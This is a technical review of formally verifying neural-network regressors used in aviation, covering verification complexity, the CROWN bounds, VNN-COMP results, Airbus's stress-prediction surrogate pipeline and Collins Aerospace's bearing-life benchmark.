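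Sälzer and Lange prove that verification is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves such a problem quickly in every case, and finding one would give fast algorithms for thousands of other hard problems. Sälzer and Lange also found gaps in earlier proofs. One argued that an algorithm could guess a counterexample and check it, without showing that a counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. They fix this by guessing the activation pattern instead, then using linear programming to efficiently find a matching input if one exists.

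The other half of the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 for false or 1 for true. The expression 1 − max(1 − a − b − c, 0) is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. One ReLU can therefore represent the condition "a or b or c", and a layer of them can represent a long list of such conditions. The network can reach a certain output exactly when all the conditions can be true together, and deciding whether they can is a standard NP-complete problem. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make verification this hard. The 2026 competition includes 100 puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables each, to test whether verifiers give correct answers.

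The theorem means that no known method is guaranteed to be fast. Verifying a network that predicts stress may still be fast, because the network was not designed to encode a puzzle. Sälzer and Lange also prove that if the number of ReLUs is bounded, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem. ReLUs with a fixed state can be replaced by linear formulas, so in practice only the ambiguous ones count toward that number.

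### A dead sensor can be easier than a 40 per cent error

If the second sensor in the worked network fails low, x₂ can be anything from 0 to 1.05, an error of up to 100 per cent, while the error in x₁ is still at most 5 per cent.

| Input set | Range of z₂ | Ambiguous ReLUs | Interval bounds on y | CROWN | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs ±5% | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
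| Both inputs ±40% | −0.2 to 2.2 | 1 | −0.4 to 4.2 | 1.07 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| x₁ ±5%, x₂ from 0 to 1.05 | 0.85 to 2.1 | 0 | −0.2 to 2.3 | 0 to 2.1 | 0 to 2.1 |

No ReLU is ambiguous in the last row, so CROWN is exact and there is nothing to split. The network is still unsafe, because when x₂ is 0 the two neurons cancel and the prediction falls from 2 to 0. How easy a network is to verify has little to do with whether it is safe.

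The result also depends on which sensor fails. If x₁ can fall to 0 while x₂ stays within its 5 per cent range, z₂ runs from −1.05 to 1.15 and the ReLU is ambiguous again, though the output never falls below 0.95.

Increasing the perturbation can make verification harder when the new input set contains the old one, because widening a set can increase the number of ambiguous ReLUs but never reduce it. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) measures this effect on a classifier by comparing two runs of the network. Its method proved the property at every confidence threshold from 0.6 upwards with a perturbation of 0.001, but ran out of time or memory at thresholds of 0.8 and below with a perturbation of 0.01.

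Problems can also get harder with no change to the perturbation at all. A tool called Relusplitter, which the competition uses to generate problems, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more ambiguous ReLUs. The worked network shows how this is possible (Relusplitter's own construction may differ). With 5 per cent changes, z₁ is always positive, but it can be rewritten as

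z₁ = 3 + max(z₁ − 3, 0) − max(3 − z₁, 0).

Both new ReLUs are ambiguous because z₁ can be just above or just below 3. The outputs are identical, but the best lower bound from straight lines drops from 1.9 to 1.825.

Counting ambiguous ReLUs is still only a rough guide. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, tested five verifiers on problems whose answers they knew in advance. The share of ambiguous ReLUs made little difference to the number of timeouts when the output was sensitive to only a few input directions. They estimate the number of such directions from the gradient, as

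(|g₁| + |g₂| + … )² / (g₁² + g₂² + … ),

where gᵢ is the output's sensitivity to input i. This equals 1 if one input has all the influence and 216 if 216 inputs share it equally.

Sensor failures are easier to verify when they affect only a few inputs. If two channels are free and the other 214 readings are exact, the input set has two dimensions, however wide it is. A verifier can cut both ranges into 100 pieces and check 10,000 small boxes. If all 216 inputs can vary, cutting each range just once gives 2²¹⁶ boxes. If the two channels are free and the healthy readings can vary by a few per cent, the set also has 216 dimensions, but it is narrow in 214 of them.

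Verification is even harder when nobody knows which channels will fail. Work on image classifiers has studied the equivalent problem, in which a few pixels at unknown positions may take any value. *FocusBranch* (2026) verified 99.8 per cent of its candidate problems with three changed pixels, 98.8 per cent with four and 86.6 per cent with five, but attempted the largest networks only with three. These figures are encouraging for aircraft systems, where the concern is usually two or three simultaneous failures, although a regressor's tolerance may be harder to meet than the requirement that a label stay the same.

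### Where the slow problems are

Suppose each input of the network in the worked example can vary by up to a fraction p of its value. The lowest output is then 2(1 − p), so the requirement y ≥ 1.1 holds only up to p = 45 per cent. Interval bounds give a lower limit of 2 − 6p, which proves the requirement up to 15 per cent. CROWN gives the exact minimum up to p = 1/3, where the second ReLU becomes ambiguous, and a lower limit of 8/3 − 4p beyond that, which proves the requirement up to about 39 per cent.

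| Change allowed in each input | Requirement | Cheapest method that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | True | Interval bounds |
| 15% to about 39.2% | True | CROWN |
| About 39.2% to 45% | True | CROWN with a split or a cut |
| Above 45% | False | One step of a gradient attack |

The perturbation sizes that take a lot of computation to decide span less than six percentage points, just below the size at which the requirement becomes false. At much smaller sizes, even crude bounds prove the requirement with margin. Above the threshold, the attack finds a counterexample simply by following the gradient to x₂ = 1 − p.

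Larger networks have the same pattern, and the width of the band depends on how loose the bounds are. The property is often false on very wide sets, because they include readings from dead sensors or impossible combinations of loads, and an attack will usually find a counterexample quickly. Running times may therefore rise and then fall as an engineer widens a set.

Figures from the 2026 competition fit this account. One benchmark comes from a trial in which α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 image-classification problems and ran out of time on 2,994. On the CIFAR-10 image set, two networks tested with the smaller perturbation, 2/255 of the brightness range, had timeout rates of 6.6 and 14.3 per cent. At 8/255, both rates were 1.3 per cent. The published accuracies imply that the wider perturbation changed the label from correct to incorrect for 20 to 22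 per cent of all images, compared with 11 per cent for the smaller one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the developers trained each network for the perturbation at which they tested it, and such training also makes bounds tighter.

A verifier often has to be sophisticated to prove a true property, but seldom to refute a false one. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, tries PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for the winner, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. It entered 17 benchmarks to the winner's 24, which must account for some of the gap in proofs, though it evidently reduced the number of counterexamples much less.

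### Errors close to the limit

Troxell and colleagues built some of their problems to lie inside the difficult band. They used mixed-integer programming to calculate the exact perturbation at which a small network's answer changes, then made the input set slightly smaller. Each of the five verifiers solved between 19 and 27 of these 31 problems, within ten minutes per problem. When the set was 99.9 per cent of the critical size, several verifiers reported counterexamples that could not exist, probably because of numerical tolerance. In the worked network, a perturbation of 99.9 per cent of the critical 45 per cent leaves y only 0.0009 above its limit, so a small allowance for rounding can reverse the answer.

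The competition tightened its rules in 2026 for this reason. A reported counterexample must now lie exactly inside the input set. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but Ladner and colleagues no longer let such a result overrule another tool's proof. Engineers can avoid most of these disputes by setting requirements whose verdicts don't depend on the fourth decimal place.

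Troxell and colleagues also found a bug that made a popular verifier report false properties as proved, an error that is much harder to detect than a false counterexample. The developers have since fixed the bug, which affected properties that a network can violate in any of several ways. Regression properties are usually of this kind. For example, a network can violate the bow tie at any of its 162 limits.

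## The Airbus study of stress predictions from aircraft loads

Ducoffe and colleagues ran a gradient attack, CROWN and a mixed-integer solver in sequence on Airbus networks that predict stress from loads. For each of the two networks with full published figures, the three methods together determined whether the bow tie property held at each of the 1,000 test points. It failed at about 45 per cent of them.

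### Maintenance for individual aircraft

Repeated loads slowly crack metal structures, so airlines inspect them on a schedule. In *Route to Condition Based Maintenance in the Commercial Aviation Industry*, Daverschot, van Doeselaar and colleagues explain that all aircraft of one configuration currently follow the same schedule, although their payloads, flight times, weather, runway roughness and taxiing times differ. A schedule that is safe for the most heavily used aircraft therefore requires unnecessary inspections of the others.

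Airbus aircraft already record much of the data that a tailored schedule would require. The first A300 recorded fewer than 100 parameters, while the A350 records up to 3,500. Daverschot and colleagues want to feed these records into a "Fatigue Digital Twin", a computer model of how much fatigue life one particular aircraft has used. The model would calculate loads from flight parameters such as weight and acceleration, then stresses from the loads, and fatigue damage from the stresses.

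Conventional tools are slow to calculate stresses from loads. Engineers use finite element simulations, which divide a structure into many small pieces and calculate how each one deforms. They must also work out the expected sequence of loads and count the load cycles, which often takes several teams, according to *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025). Baris, O'Higgins and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling the Journey Towards Condition Based Maintenance for Airframe*, doubt that conventional methods can keep up with the number of daily airline flights. A trained network predicts all 81 stresses almost instantly.

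Airbus has worked on this idea for some years. In *Machine Learning Application on Aircraft Fatigue Stress Predictions*, O'Higgins, Graham and Daverschot (2019) proposed predicting the loads inside a structure from recorded speed, altitude and acceleration. They expected validation to need other evidence, such as full-scale tests and theoretical analysis.

The calculations would run on the ground after each flight. Baris and colleagues explain that processing on board might require changes to the aircraft's systems, while on the ground an engineer can examine the results before anyone uses them. A wrong prediction therefore does not endanger the flight that produced the data, but the danger builds up over many flights if the network repeatedly predicts too little stress.

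### The networks and the test points

Ducoffe and colleagues trained five networks of the design described earlier, with 216 inputs, 330 ReLUs and 81 outputs. Training ranged from 2 to 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), which let the team examine whether longer training makes a network more stable.

All five were research prototypes, less mature than the models Airbus was then developing for maintenance, so the failure rates below are not those of a product. But Airbus uses this kind of model widely. Grihon's *Surrogate Models at Airbus* reports many applications in the company's engineering work and calls the models' verification and validation "particularly sensitive".

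At each test point, every load could vary independently by up to 5 per cent, and all 81 predictions had to stay within the bow tie's limits.

### From attack to proof

The first stage attacked each test point with projected gradient descent (PGD). One successful attack on any output refuted the property at that point. If no attack succeeded, the point went to CROWN, as implemented in Airbus's open-source library decomon. If CROWN could not prove the property there, the point went to an Airbus program built around a mixed-integer solver.

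| | 2-epoch network | 500-epoch network |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by PGD | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the solver program | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the solver program alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Combining the methods was about 16 times faster for the first network and 3.4 times faster for the second. For the 2-epoch network, nearly all of the speedup came from the attack. The solver program calculates bounds before it calls the solver, and these bounds proved the property at all but four of the points where the attack had found no counterexample, so leaving out CROWN made little difference to the running time.

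Bounds cannot show that the property is false at a point, so without the PGD attack, the solver had to search for a counterexample at each of the 442 points where the attack could find one quickly. Avoiding those searches saved about 250 seconds, or a little over half a second per point.

The 500-epoch network took longer because more points needed the solver. PGD and CROWN should take about as long on both networks, which are the same size, and they took at most 16.6 seconds on the first. That leaves roughly 300 seconds for the solver on 23 points, or 13 seconds each. The property probably holds by only a small margin at these points, and such points were the hardest to decide in the previous section.

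Ducoffe and colleagues found that CROWN generally did worse with more training epochs. This is probably because training enlarges some weights, which widens the calculated intervals and makes more ReLUs ambiguous. They were considering passing CROWN's bounds to the solver instead of the looser ones the program calculates.

Airbus has published the pipeline as an open-source library called Airobas. Users can load their own network and data, define a property, choose the stages and add other verifiers. Its examples include a surrogate for braking distance on a runway.

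### Which points failed

PGD found every violation. The team knows this only because CROWN and the solver proved the property at all the remaining points. For these networks, engineers could reasonably use the attack alone to compare designs during development and save the proofs for the final version. But Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may need stronger attacks, so the result may not hold for the networks Airbus hopes to build.

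Longer training did not reduce the failure rate, which was 44.2 per cent after 2 epochs and 44.8 per cent after 500. A comparison of the 50-epoch and 2,000-epoch networks led to the same conclusion, although the effect varied a lot between outputs. Ordinary training penalises errors at the training points but does not directly penalise predictions that change too much when the loads change slightly.

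Some outputs failed far more often than others when Ducoffe and colleagues attacked the 50-epoch network. They attacked each output once in each direction at every test point, for a total of 162,000 attacks. In her November 2024 slides, Ducoffe describes about 40 per cent of the outputs as problematic, which would be about 32 of the 81. The study attacked the outputs in numerical order, but starting with the most vulnerable ones will usually find a counterexample sooner at points that have one.

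Most counterexamples occurred where the original prediction exceeded 10. Below 10, in the knot of the bow tie, the networks almost never violated the property. The tolerance in that range is large in relative terms, whereas above 10 even a perfect model can violate the property when loads oppose each other.

The similar failure rates after 2 and 500 epochs could mean that the tolerance is too strict, because networks should keep failing a requirement that conflicts with the physics however long they train. They could equally mean that the networks are unstable because nothing in their training discouraged instability. The failure counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, but running the reference simulation on some of the counterexamples could. Until that is done, the 45 per cent figure should not be treated simply as the networks' error rate.

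### Training for stability

Airbus planned early on to use counterexamples in training. Baris and colleagues describe a loop in which engineers search for inputs the model handles badly, add them to the training data and retrain, until the model is accurate and hard to attack.

Ducoffe gives the first results in her November 2024 slides. She puts the stability of the "current models" at about 40 per cent, compared with 55 to 56 per cent of points in the published study. The lower figure may describe newer networks, but she does not explain the difference. She also presents three ways to increase stability.

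The first is data augmentation, which trains the network on both an original input and a disturbed copy to reduce the sum of the two errors. The target for the disturbed copy can be the correct answer for the original input, or it can be set by stability clipping, which takes the network's own prediction for the disturbed copy and moves it to the nearest tolerance limit if it is outside the tolerance.

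Suppose the correct stress is 40 and the limits are 38 and 42.

| Prediction for the disturbed copy | Error if the target is the original answer | Error with stability clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 | 0 |
| 45 | 5 | 3 |

Clipping penalises only the part of the change that breaks the requirement, so the network can still respond to real changes in load, up to the tolerance. When the target is the original answer, training discourages every response to the disturbance, including correct ones.

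The second approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant by limiting its weights. The third, certified training, uses the verifier during training. At each step, decomon calculates bounds on the predictions for a box of perturbed inputs. Alongside the usual penalty for inaccurate predictions, training adds one penalty if the upper bound is above the permitted range and another if the lower bound is below it. Because the bounds cover every input in the box, training does not have to find the worst one first.

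In her April 2025 slides, Ducoffe suggests two ways of calculating these bounds. One uses interval bounds throughout, and the other uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the output. When the inputs of the two-neuron network from the previous section vary by 5 per cent, its output stays between 1.9 and 2.1, but interval bounds give 1.7 to 2.3. If the permitted range were 1.8 to 2.2, interval bounds would penalise the network even though it already met the requirement. CROWN's bounds are exact here, so they would not penalise it.

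Training with loose bounds can therefore reduce accuracy without improving stability. But it produces a network that is easy to verify, because its bounds fit within the limits even when they are calculated with little compute. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) takes a similar approach outside aviation, adding interval bounds to the training objective of ReLU surrogates. This works because ordinary gradient-based training can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds.

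Airbus tried certified training on five of the problematic outputs, with a separate network for each. Ducoffe reports that attacks succeeded 5 to 10 per cent less often than on the earlier models. The gain is modest, though she calls it promising. She does not say whether the figure means percentage points or a relative change. If the earlier success rate had been 30 per cent, a reduction in percentage points would bring it down to between 20 and 25 per cent, but a relative reduction only to between 27 and 28.5 per cent.

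The result also measures successful attacks, so we cannot infer from it how many more points a verifier could prove. And it comes from single-output networks, which do not have to share their neurons among 81 predictions. Airbus could run separate networks for the worst outputs, but if about 32 are problematic, it would have to train and verify many more networks.

The April 2025 slides add no new figures for the stress network. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), which has two Airbus authors, states that certified training can reduce but not eliminate a network's sensitivity to small disturbances.

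### Finding the loads that matter

*Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, 2025) uses the pipeline to find which loads a prediction depends on in the same 216-input, 81-output stress model. For a given prediction, the method looks for a small set of loads that, if kept at their original values, ensure the property holds however the other loads vary within the input set. This set is empty if the bow tie already holds at that point; otherwise, it contains the loads that would have to be exact for the prediction to be stable.

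The basic procedure goes through the loads one at a time and asks the solver whether each can vary too. This takes 216 solver calls. Boumazouza's preliminary results show how much the faster stages help:

| | Solver only | Full pipeline | Pipeline that frees loads in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per explanation | about 19 min | about 11 min | 2.14 s |
| Average number of loads held fixed | 107 | 72 | 36 |
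| Calls to the solver | 216 | 13 | 4 |

The sizes differ because the result depends on the order in which the method frees the loads. A single calculation freed 176 of the 216 loads on average.

That calculation uses CROWN's linear bounds. Each bound is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the verifier can calculate the most that each load could add to a prediction. For example, suppose a prediction is at least 1 below its upper limit when the loads are undisturbed, and three loads could add at most 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. The first and third can vary together because they add at most 0.9. The first and second could add 1.1, so the bound does not guarantee that both can vary safely, although each is safe alone. The method chooses the largest group of loads for which the bounds keep every prediction within its limits.

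Boumazouza and colleagues prove that it is unsound to let several inputs vary together just because each passed a separate check. Likewise, a proof that the network tolerates the loss of any one sensor does not show that it tolerates the loss of two.

The explanations could also help with the failures in the original study. If the same 36 or so loads kept appearing, Airbus could try to measure or calculate those loads more accurately and verify the network with a smaller disturbance on them. Ducoffe's 2024 slides mention the related use of removing inputs and outputs that the model does not need.

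### What 5 per cent leaves out

The published study disturbed each load by at most 5 per cent, so it does not show how the networks behave under abnormal loads or with failed sensors. Its counterexamples remain valid for any larger percentage if the tolerance stays the same, so at least 442 points for one network and 448 for the other would also fail. The study does not show whether the points that passed would still pass beyond 5 per cent.

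Even the counterexamples do not carry over to the case where a single input fails. A counterexample that changes many loads slightly is usually outside the set of inputs in which one load reads zero and the other 215 are exact. The network might therefore fail the original test at a point but pass the single-failure test there, or vice versa.

The 216 inputs are loads, not sensor readings. In the process that Daverschot and colleagues describe, Airbus calculates these loads from recorded flight parameters. One faulty accelerometer could therefore disturb many loads at once, in a pattern that depends on that calculation. To build a realistic input set, an engineer would first have to pass the sensor fault through the calculation.

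Airbus's tools could handle some of these sets. According to Ducoffe's 2025 slides, decomon accepts boxes, convex hulls and, when there are few inputs, general sets with flat faces. An engineer could give it the convex hull of simulated hard landings, or a box in which one load covers its full range. It is unknown whether CROWN would still settle most points.

Such tests would be useful because Airbus also has surrogates for abnormal events. Daverschot and colleagues describe models that estimate the ground loads after an unusual landing, so that an airline can decide what the aircraft needs before it flies again.

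For inputs outside the model's intended range, Baris and colleagues rely partly on the surrounding system. They expect it to raise an alert, conventional calculations to be available as a back-up, and a fatigue engineer to check the results. Daverschot and colleagues add that engineers could trace an unusual fatigue estimate back through the stresses and loads to the sensor readings. These checks work best when the error looks unusual. A sensor frozen at a plausible value may not trigger an alert. If the network then predicts a stress that is too low but still ordinary, the engineer has no obvious reason to investigate.

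## The Collins Aerospace estimator of remaining useful life

In the Airbus study, every load varied by up to 5 per cent. Collins Aerospace has published verification problems for a bearing-life estimator in which only 2 to 16 inputs change at a time, but each by up to 40 per cent. These problems are the clearest public test of large perturbations on an aviation regressor, though the perturbations may be less severe than they appear from the percentages.

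### The network

The estimator takes as input a time window of condition indicators, which are numbers that engineers calculate from sensor signals to track a component's health. It outputs a single number, the remaining useful life (RUL) of a bearing. Maintenance staff on the ground can use this estimate to decide when to inspect the bearing, replace it or change its lubricant.

Each convolution in the network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the time window. With the weights −1 and 1, for example, the readings 3, 3, 5 and 9 become 0, 2 and 4. This convolution measures how fast an indicator is rising at each point in the window.

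Collins provides three versions of the network, which differ in the number of these weight sets and in input size. According to Ladner and colleagues, they have 400 to 800 inputs and roughly 60,000 to 262,000 weights and biases. The smallest has slightly fewer weights and biases than the Airbus stress network. The Collins network has one output instead of the Airbus network's 81, so there are two limits to check instead of 162, and a gradient attack has only two targets.

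### What Collins wants verified

Collins specifies three kinds of property. Below, x is a recorded input from the test data, x′ is a changed version of it, and f is the predicted RUL.

- Robustness: if |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ p·|xᵢ| for each of 2 to 16 chosen inputs, and all other inputs stay the same, then l ≤ f(x′) ≤ u. The perturbation p is between 5 and 40 per cent.
- Monotonicity: if indicators that increase with wear rise by up to s, then f(x′) ≤ f(x). The shift s is between 5 and 20 per cent.
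- "If-then": if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for the inputs in question, then l ≤ f(x) ≤ u.

The robustness property is a form of local stability, and Kirov and Rollini call it stability in their paper on the benchmark. A network that predicts the same RUL for every input would pass both the robustness and monotonicity tests. It could fail an if-then test, because the permitted range there is based on engineers' expectations, not the network's own prediction.

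A script generates the robustness and monotonicity problems around randomly chosen test points. Anyone can produce new problems by changing the random seed, which makes it harder for developers to tune a tool to a known list.

The monotonicity problems compare x′ with a fixed test point, so they need only one copy of the network. This suited the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, which could not describe properties involving two copies. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can describe such properties. Engineers could now specify that, for any pair of inputs in the operational design domain (ODD), more wear never lengthens the predicted life. The 2026 competition includes 50 monotonicity problems that exist only in the new version, but they concern collision-avoidance networks.

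### How severe is a 40 per cent change?

The answer depends partly on the output tolerance, which the competition's description of the benchmark does not give. The limits l and u are in the specification files that Collins publishes with the networks. If a bearing has a predicted 100 hours left and 16 inputs change by 40 per cent, keeping the prediction between 95 and 105 hours could be a demanding test, while keeping it between 50 and 150 could be easy.

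The description also does not specify whether the percentage is a share of the reading or of the scale. The formula above uses the reading, which is the usual meaning. For an indicator that reads 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, a 40 per cent change is then 8, whereas it would be 40 if the percentage were a share of the scale.

The number of inputs matters as much as the size of the change. Suppose a network simply adds up 400 inputs that contribute equally to the prediction. Changing 16 of them by 40 per cent shifts the prediction by

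16/400 × 40% = 1.6%.

The smallest perturbation in the benchmark, 5 per cent on two inputs, would shift the prediction of a network that relied equally on every input by 0.025 per cent. The Airbus perturbation of 5 per cent on every input would shift it by 5 per cent, three times as much as the largest Collins perturbation. Real networks rely on some inputs far more than others. If the 16 inputs in the largest Collins perturbation accounted for half of the prediction, the shift would be 20 per cent, so the choice of which inputs to perturb can make an easy problem hard.

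The description does not connect the percentages to a sensor fault. The ranges of sizes and input counts and the random choice of test points seem meant to vary the difficulty, and Collins says the complexity of the if-then problems depends on the width of their ranges.

Some real faults would still fall inside these sets. A brief glitch that corrupts several indicators at one moment changes only a few inputs, and a robustness proof covers it if those inputs are among the ones allowed to vary and no error exceeds the limit. A lasting fault can change too many inputs. If the window holds 20 time steps and an "input" is one reading at one time step, a biased sensor changes 20 inputs for each indicator that depends on it, which is more than the benchmark's maximum of 16. A sensor that fails to zero is also outside the benchmark's sets.

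A verifier could represent the sensor's bias as a single unknown, which might well be easier than handling 16 independent errors. Collins would need to add biased-sensor cases to the benchmark before it could support a claim about sensor failures.

### From a global requirement to test points

A maintenance engineer wants the estimator to be stable for every bearing and every flight. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and their co-authors replace this global requirement with local ones at the points of the test data. They write each local requirement as linear constraints and pass it to an existing verifier.

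The method first uses abstract interpretation to bound the output. If the bounds do not prove the property, it uses simulation to search for a counterexample. Suppose the permitted RUL is 90 to 110 hours and abstract interpretation gives a range of 88 to 108. This range extends below 90, so it does not prove the property. If a simulated input then produces 89, the property is false. If the lowest simulated prediction is 93, the true minimum could be anywhere from 88 to 93, so the property is neither proved nor disproved.

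Adding simulation lets the method settle some cases that abstract interpretation alone would leave as "unknown", although the combination is still not complete. Kirov and his co-authors report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable.

The best order of the steps depends on how many properties are false. Airbus gained a lot by attacking first because its networks failed at so many test points. If nearly every property holds, most attacks find nothing and starting with the proof is quicker. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first ran a fixed number of simulations, then calculated output sets with increasing precision, and finally used an exact method where possible.

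Kirov and his co-authors acknowledge that reducing a global requirement to local ones leaves a gap. They leave an analytical bound on the error and a fuller empirical study of whether the reduction is sound in practice to future work.

A simple bound is possible when all the inputs may vary. Suppose a verifier has proved that the prediction changes by at most δ whenever no input moves more than ε from a test point t. Now take a new input x whose values are all within r of t, where r is less than ε. If a disturbance moves each value of x by at most ε − r, the disturbed input x′ is still within ε of t, so

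|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(t)| + |f(t) − f(x)| ≤ 2δ.

With ε = 40 and r = 10, for example, the network is robust to disturbances of up to 30 at the new point, but with twice the output tolerance. To extend this to the whole ODD, engineers would have to show that every possible input lies close to some test point, which is difficult for a network with 400 inputs.

The benchmark's robustness problems do not allow even this extension. Each problem holds all but 2 to 16 inputs at their recorded values. A new flight will almost certainly differ slightly from the recorded one in nearly all inputs, so it will fall outside every set that the verifier has examined. The proofs are evidence about how the network behaves near typical data, but they do not guarantee its behavior on a new flight.

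The bearing estimator was also the test case in ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins. According to Cofer, the demonstration used statistical methods to check data quality, verified stability, robustness and monotonicity, and assessed how well the tools scaled. EASA considers the demonstration concrete evidence that formal methods can help verify such models, but concludes that the tools' scalability and applicability need further development. The results were to be used in MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine-learning applications, whose members include Airbus Protect and LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory.

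### The verification competitions

The bearing benchmark has been part of the annual verification competition since 2022. In 2026 it had 62 problems and a combined time limit of six hours. It belongs to the main track, which is open only to benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for.

Verifiers have usually needed only a small fraction of that time. The table gives running times for some of the problems they proved in the first three years. The times come from Müller and colleagues for 2022, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

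| Year | Problems in this sample | One of the faster tools | One of the slower tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | about 0.3 s | about 14 s |
| 2023 | 7 | 0.8 to 1.1 s | 47 to 51 s |
| 2024 | 14 | under 2 s | 25 to 27 s |

Comparing times within a year is more informative than comparing them between years, because different tools entered each year and the problems may have changed too. The rows therefore do not show that verifiers became slower. In 2023 one tool took about 50 times as long as another to reach the same verdict, so a timeout can be due as much to the choice of verifier as to the difficulty of the property.

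The tools usually found counterexamples within seconds. In 2022, one tool needed 203 seconds to refute a property that five others refuted in less than four seconds. On another problem that year, most tools gave no answer. The verifier α,β-CROWN correctly reported that the property was false, but the organisers penalised it because its developers supplied a counterexample only after the competition.

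More worryingly, two tools received penalties in 2024 for wrong answers on at least four problems where other tools found counterexamples. One of them had correctly proved many of the true properties in two or three seconds each. Its results could have come from a tool that declared every property proved, or from one that recognised the false properties but reported invalid counterexamples. The first fault would be much more serious for an aircraft manufacturer because it would allow a dangerous network to pass, while the second would only cause extra work.

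When each run takes seconds, engineers can easily guard against such errors by running several verifiers on the same property. At least four tools attempted the benchmark in 2025: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, CORA and nnenum. In 2026, the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, attempted it again, and so did the runner-up, vibecheck. Second place is impressive for a tool that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, but an engineer would have good reason to confirm its proofs with an independent tool.

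The SuperSimple paper, which introduced the basic verifier described earlier, proposes treating a benchmark as largely solved once that tool can settle almost all of its problems. The running times suggest that much of the bearing benchmark was already easy by 2024, which is encouraging for anyone verifying a network of this size with a few varying inputs. A high score on the benchmark does not mean that the network is safe, because a verifier earns the same points for refuting a property as for proving it.

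Larger aviation networks remain much more demanding to verify. Collins has a separate benchmark in the 2026 competition's extended track, with 1.8 million weights and biases and about 1.2 million inputs. Its six problems have a combined time limit of six hours.

### Noise in battery and engine data

Pal and colleagues studied smaller disturbances that can affect many more inputs. They verified two convolutional regressors with NNV. One estimates the charge remaining in a lithium-ion battery from five measured or averaged quantities, such as voltage, current and temperature. The other estimates the RUL of a turbofan engine from 17 sensor readings and settings in a NASA simulation data set. Both networks receive 30 time steps at once, so the battery network has 150 inputs and the engine network has 510.

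NNV represents the disturbed inputs as a star set, which consists of a centre plus weighted combinations of chosen directions:

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, with linear limits on the weights α.

For example, if one reading can be off by up to 2, the star needs one direction for that reading, with a weight between −2 and 2. Each convolution or fully connected layer maps a star exactly to another star. At an ambiguous ReLU, the approximate method that Pal and colleagues used encloses the possible outputs in a slightly larger star, so the method is sound but incomplete.

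Each test disturbed one quantity or all of them, at one time step or all 30. The table gives the share of 100 consecutive predictions for which NNV proved that the output stayed within the permitted range. That range was 5 per cent either side of the actual charge for the battery and 10 either side of the actual RUL for the engine.

| Disturbed inputs | Battery network | Engine network |
|---|---|---|
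| One quantity, one step | 100% at up to 10% noise | 13% at every noise level |
| One quantity, all steps | 100% at up to 10% noise | 13%, falling to 8% at the highest level |
| All quantities, one step | 100% at 1% noise, 0% at 2.5% | 13% at every noise level |
| All quantities, all steps | 100% at 1% noise, 0% at 2.5% | No results published |

In the battery network, an error of 10 per cent in one quantity was harmless, but an error of 2.5 per cent in all five made every proof fail. The single quantity was chosen arbitrarily, so another might have mattered more. On the softer score, the average overlap with the permitted range was 74 per cent at 2.5 per cent noise and 36 per cent at 5 per cent. If the calculated ranges contained the whole permitted range, they were about 1.35 times as wide as the permitted range at 2.5 per cent noise and 2.8 times as wide at 5 per cent. In that case, the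 width grew roughly in proportion to the noise, and the proofs would have begun to fail at a little under 2 per cent.

Disturbing all 30 steps instead of one did not change the battery scores. Pal and colleagues suggest that noise in the last step may have the greatest effect on the output. If the same is true of the Collins network, a robustness problem that changes the most recent readings could be much harder to satisfy than one that changes older readings by the same percentage. With noise in one quantity, disturbing all 30 steps instead of one increased the average running time from 0.7 seconds to 21 seconds.

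The engine results reflect the network's accuracy more than its stability. Pal and colleagues centred the permitted range on the actual RUL rather than on the network's undisturbed prediction, and they acknowledge that the network followed the actual RUL poorly. If the actual RUL is 50 and the network predicts 65, the prediction fails even without noise. This probably explains why the score stayed at 13 per cent however strongly they disturbed a single time step. Centring the range on the undisturbed prediction would have shown how much instability the noise caused.

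Their text gives noise levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent for the engine, but the table of results lists 1, 2.5 and 5 per cent. The percentages refer to the mean of each quantity, which avoids the problem with zero readings. But the engine data were normalised by subtracting the mean, which leaves a mean of zero, so the percentages make sense only if they refer to the mean before normalisation.

The largest engine test, with noise in all 510 inputs, took too long to be practical. Tests with noise in one quantity at all 30 steps already took up to 108 seconds per prediction, or three hours for all 100. Pal and colleagues justify omitting the largest test partly by arguing that noise is unlikely to affect every sensor for long. That is reasonable for independent sensor noise, but less so for faults with a common cause, such as the failure of a power supply that serves several sensors.

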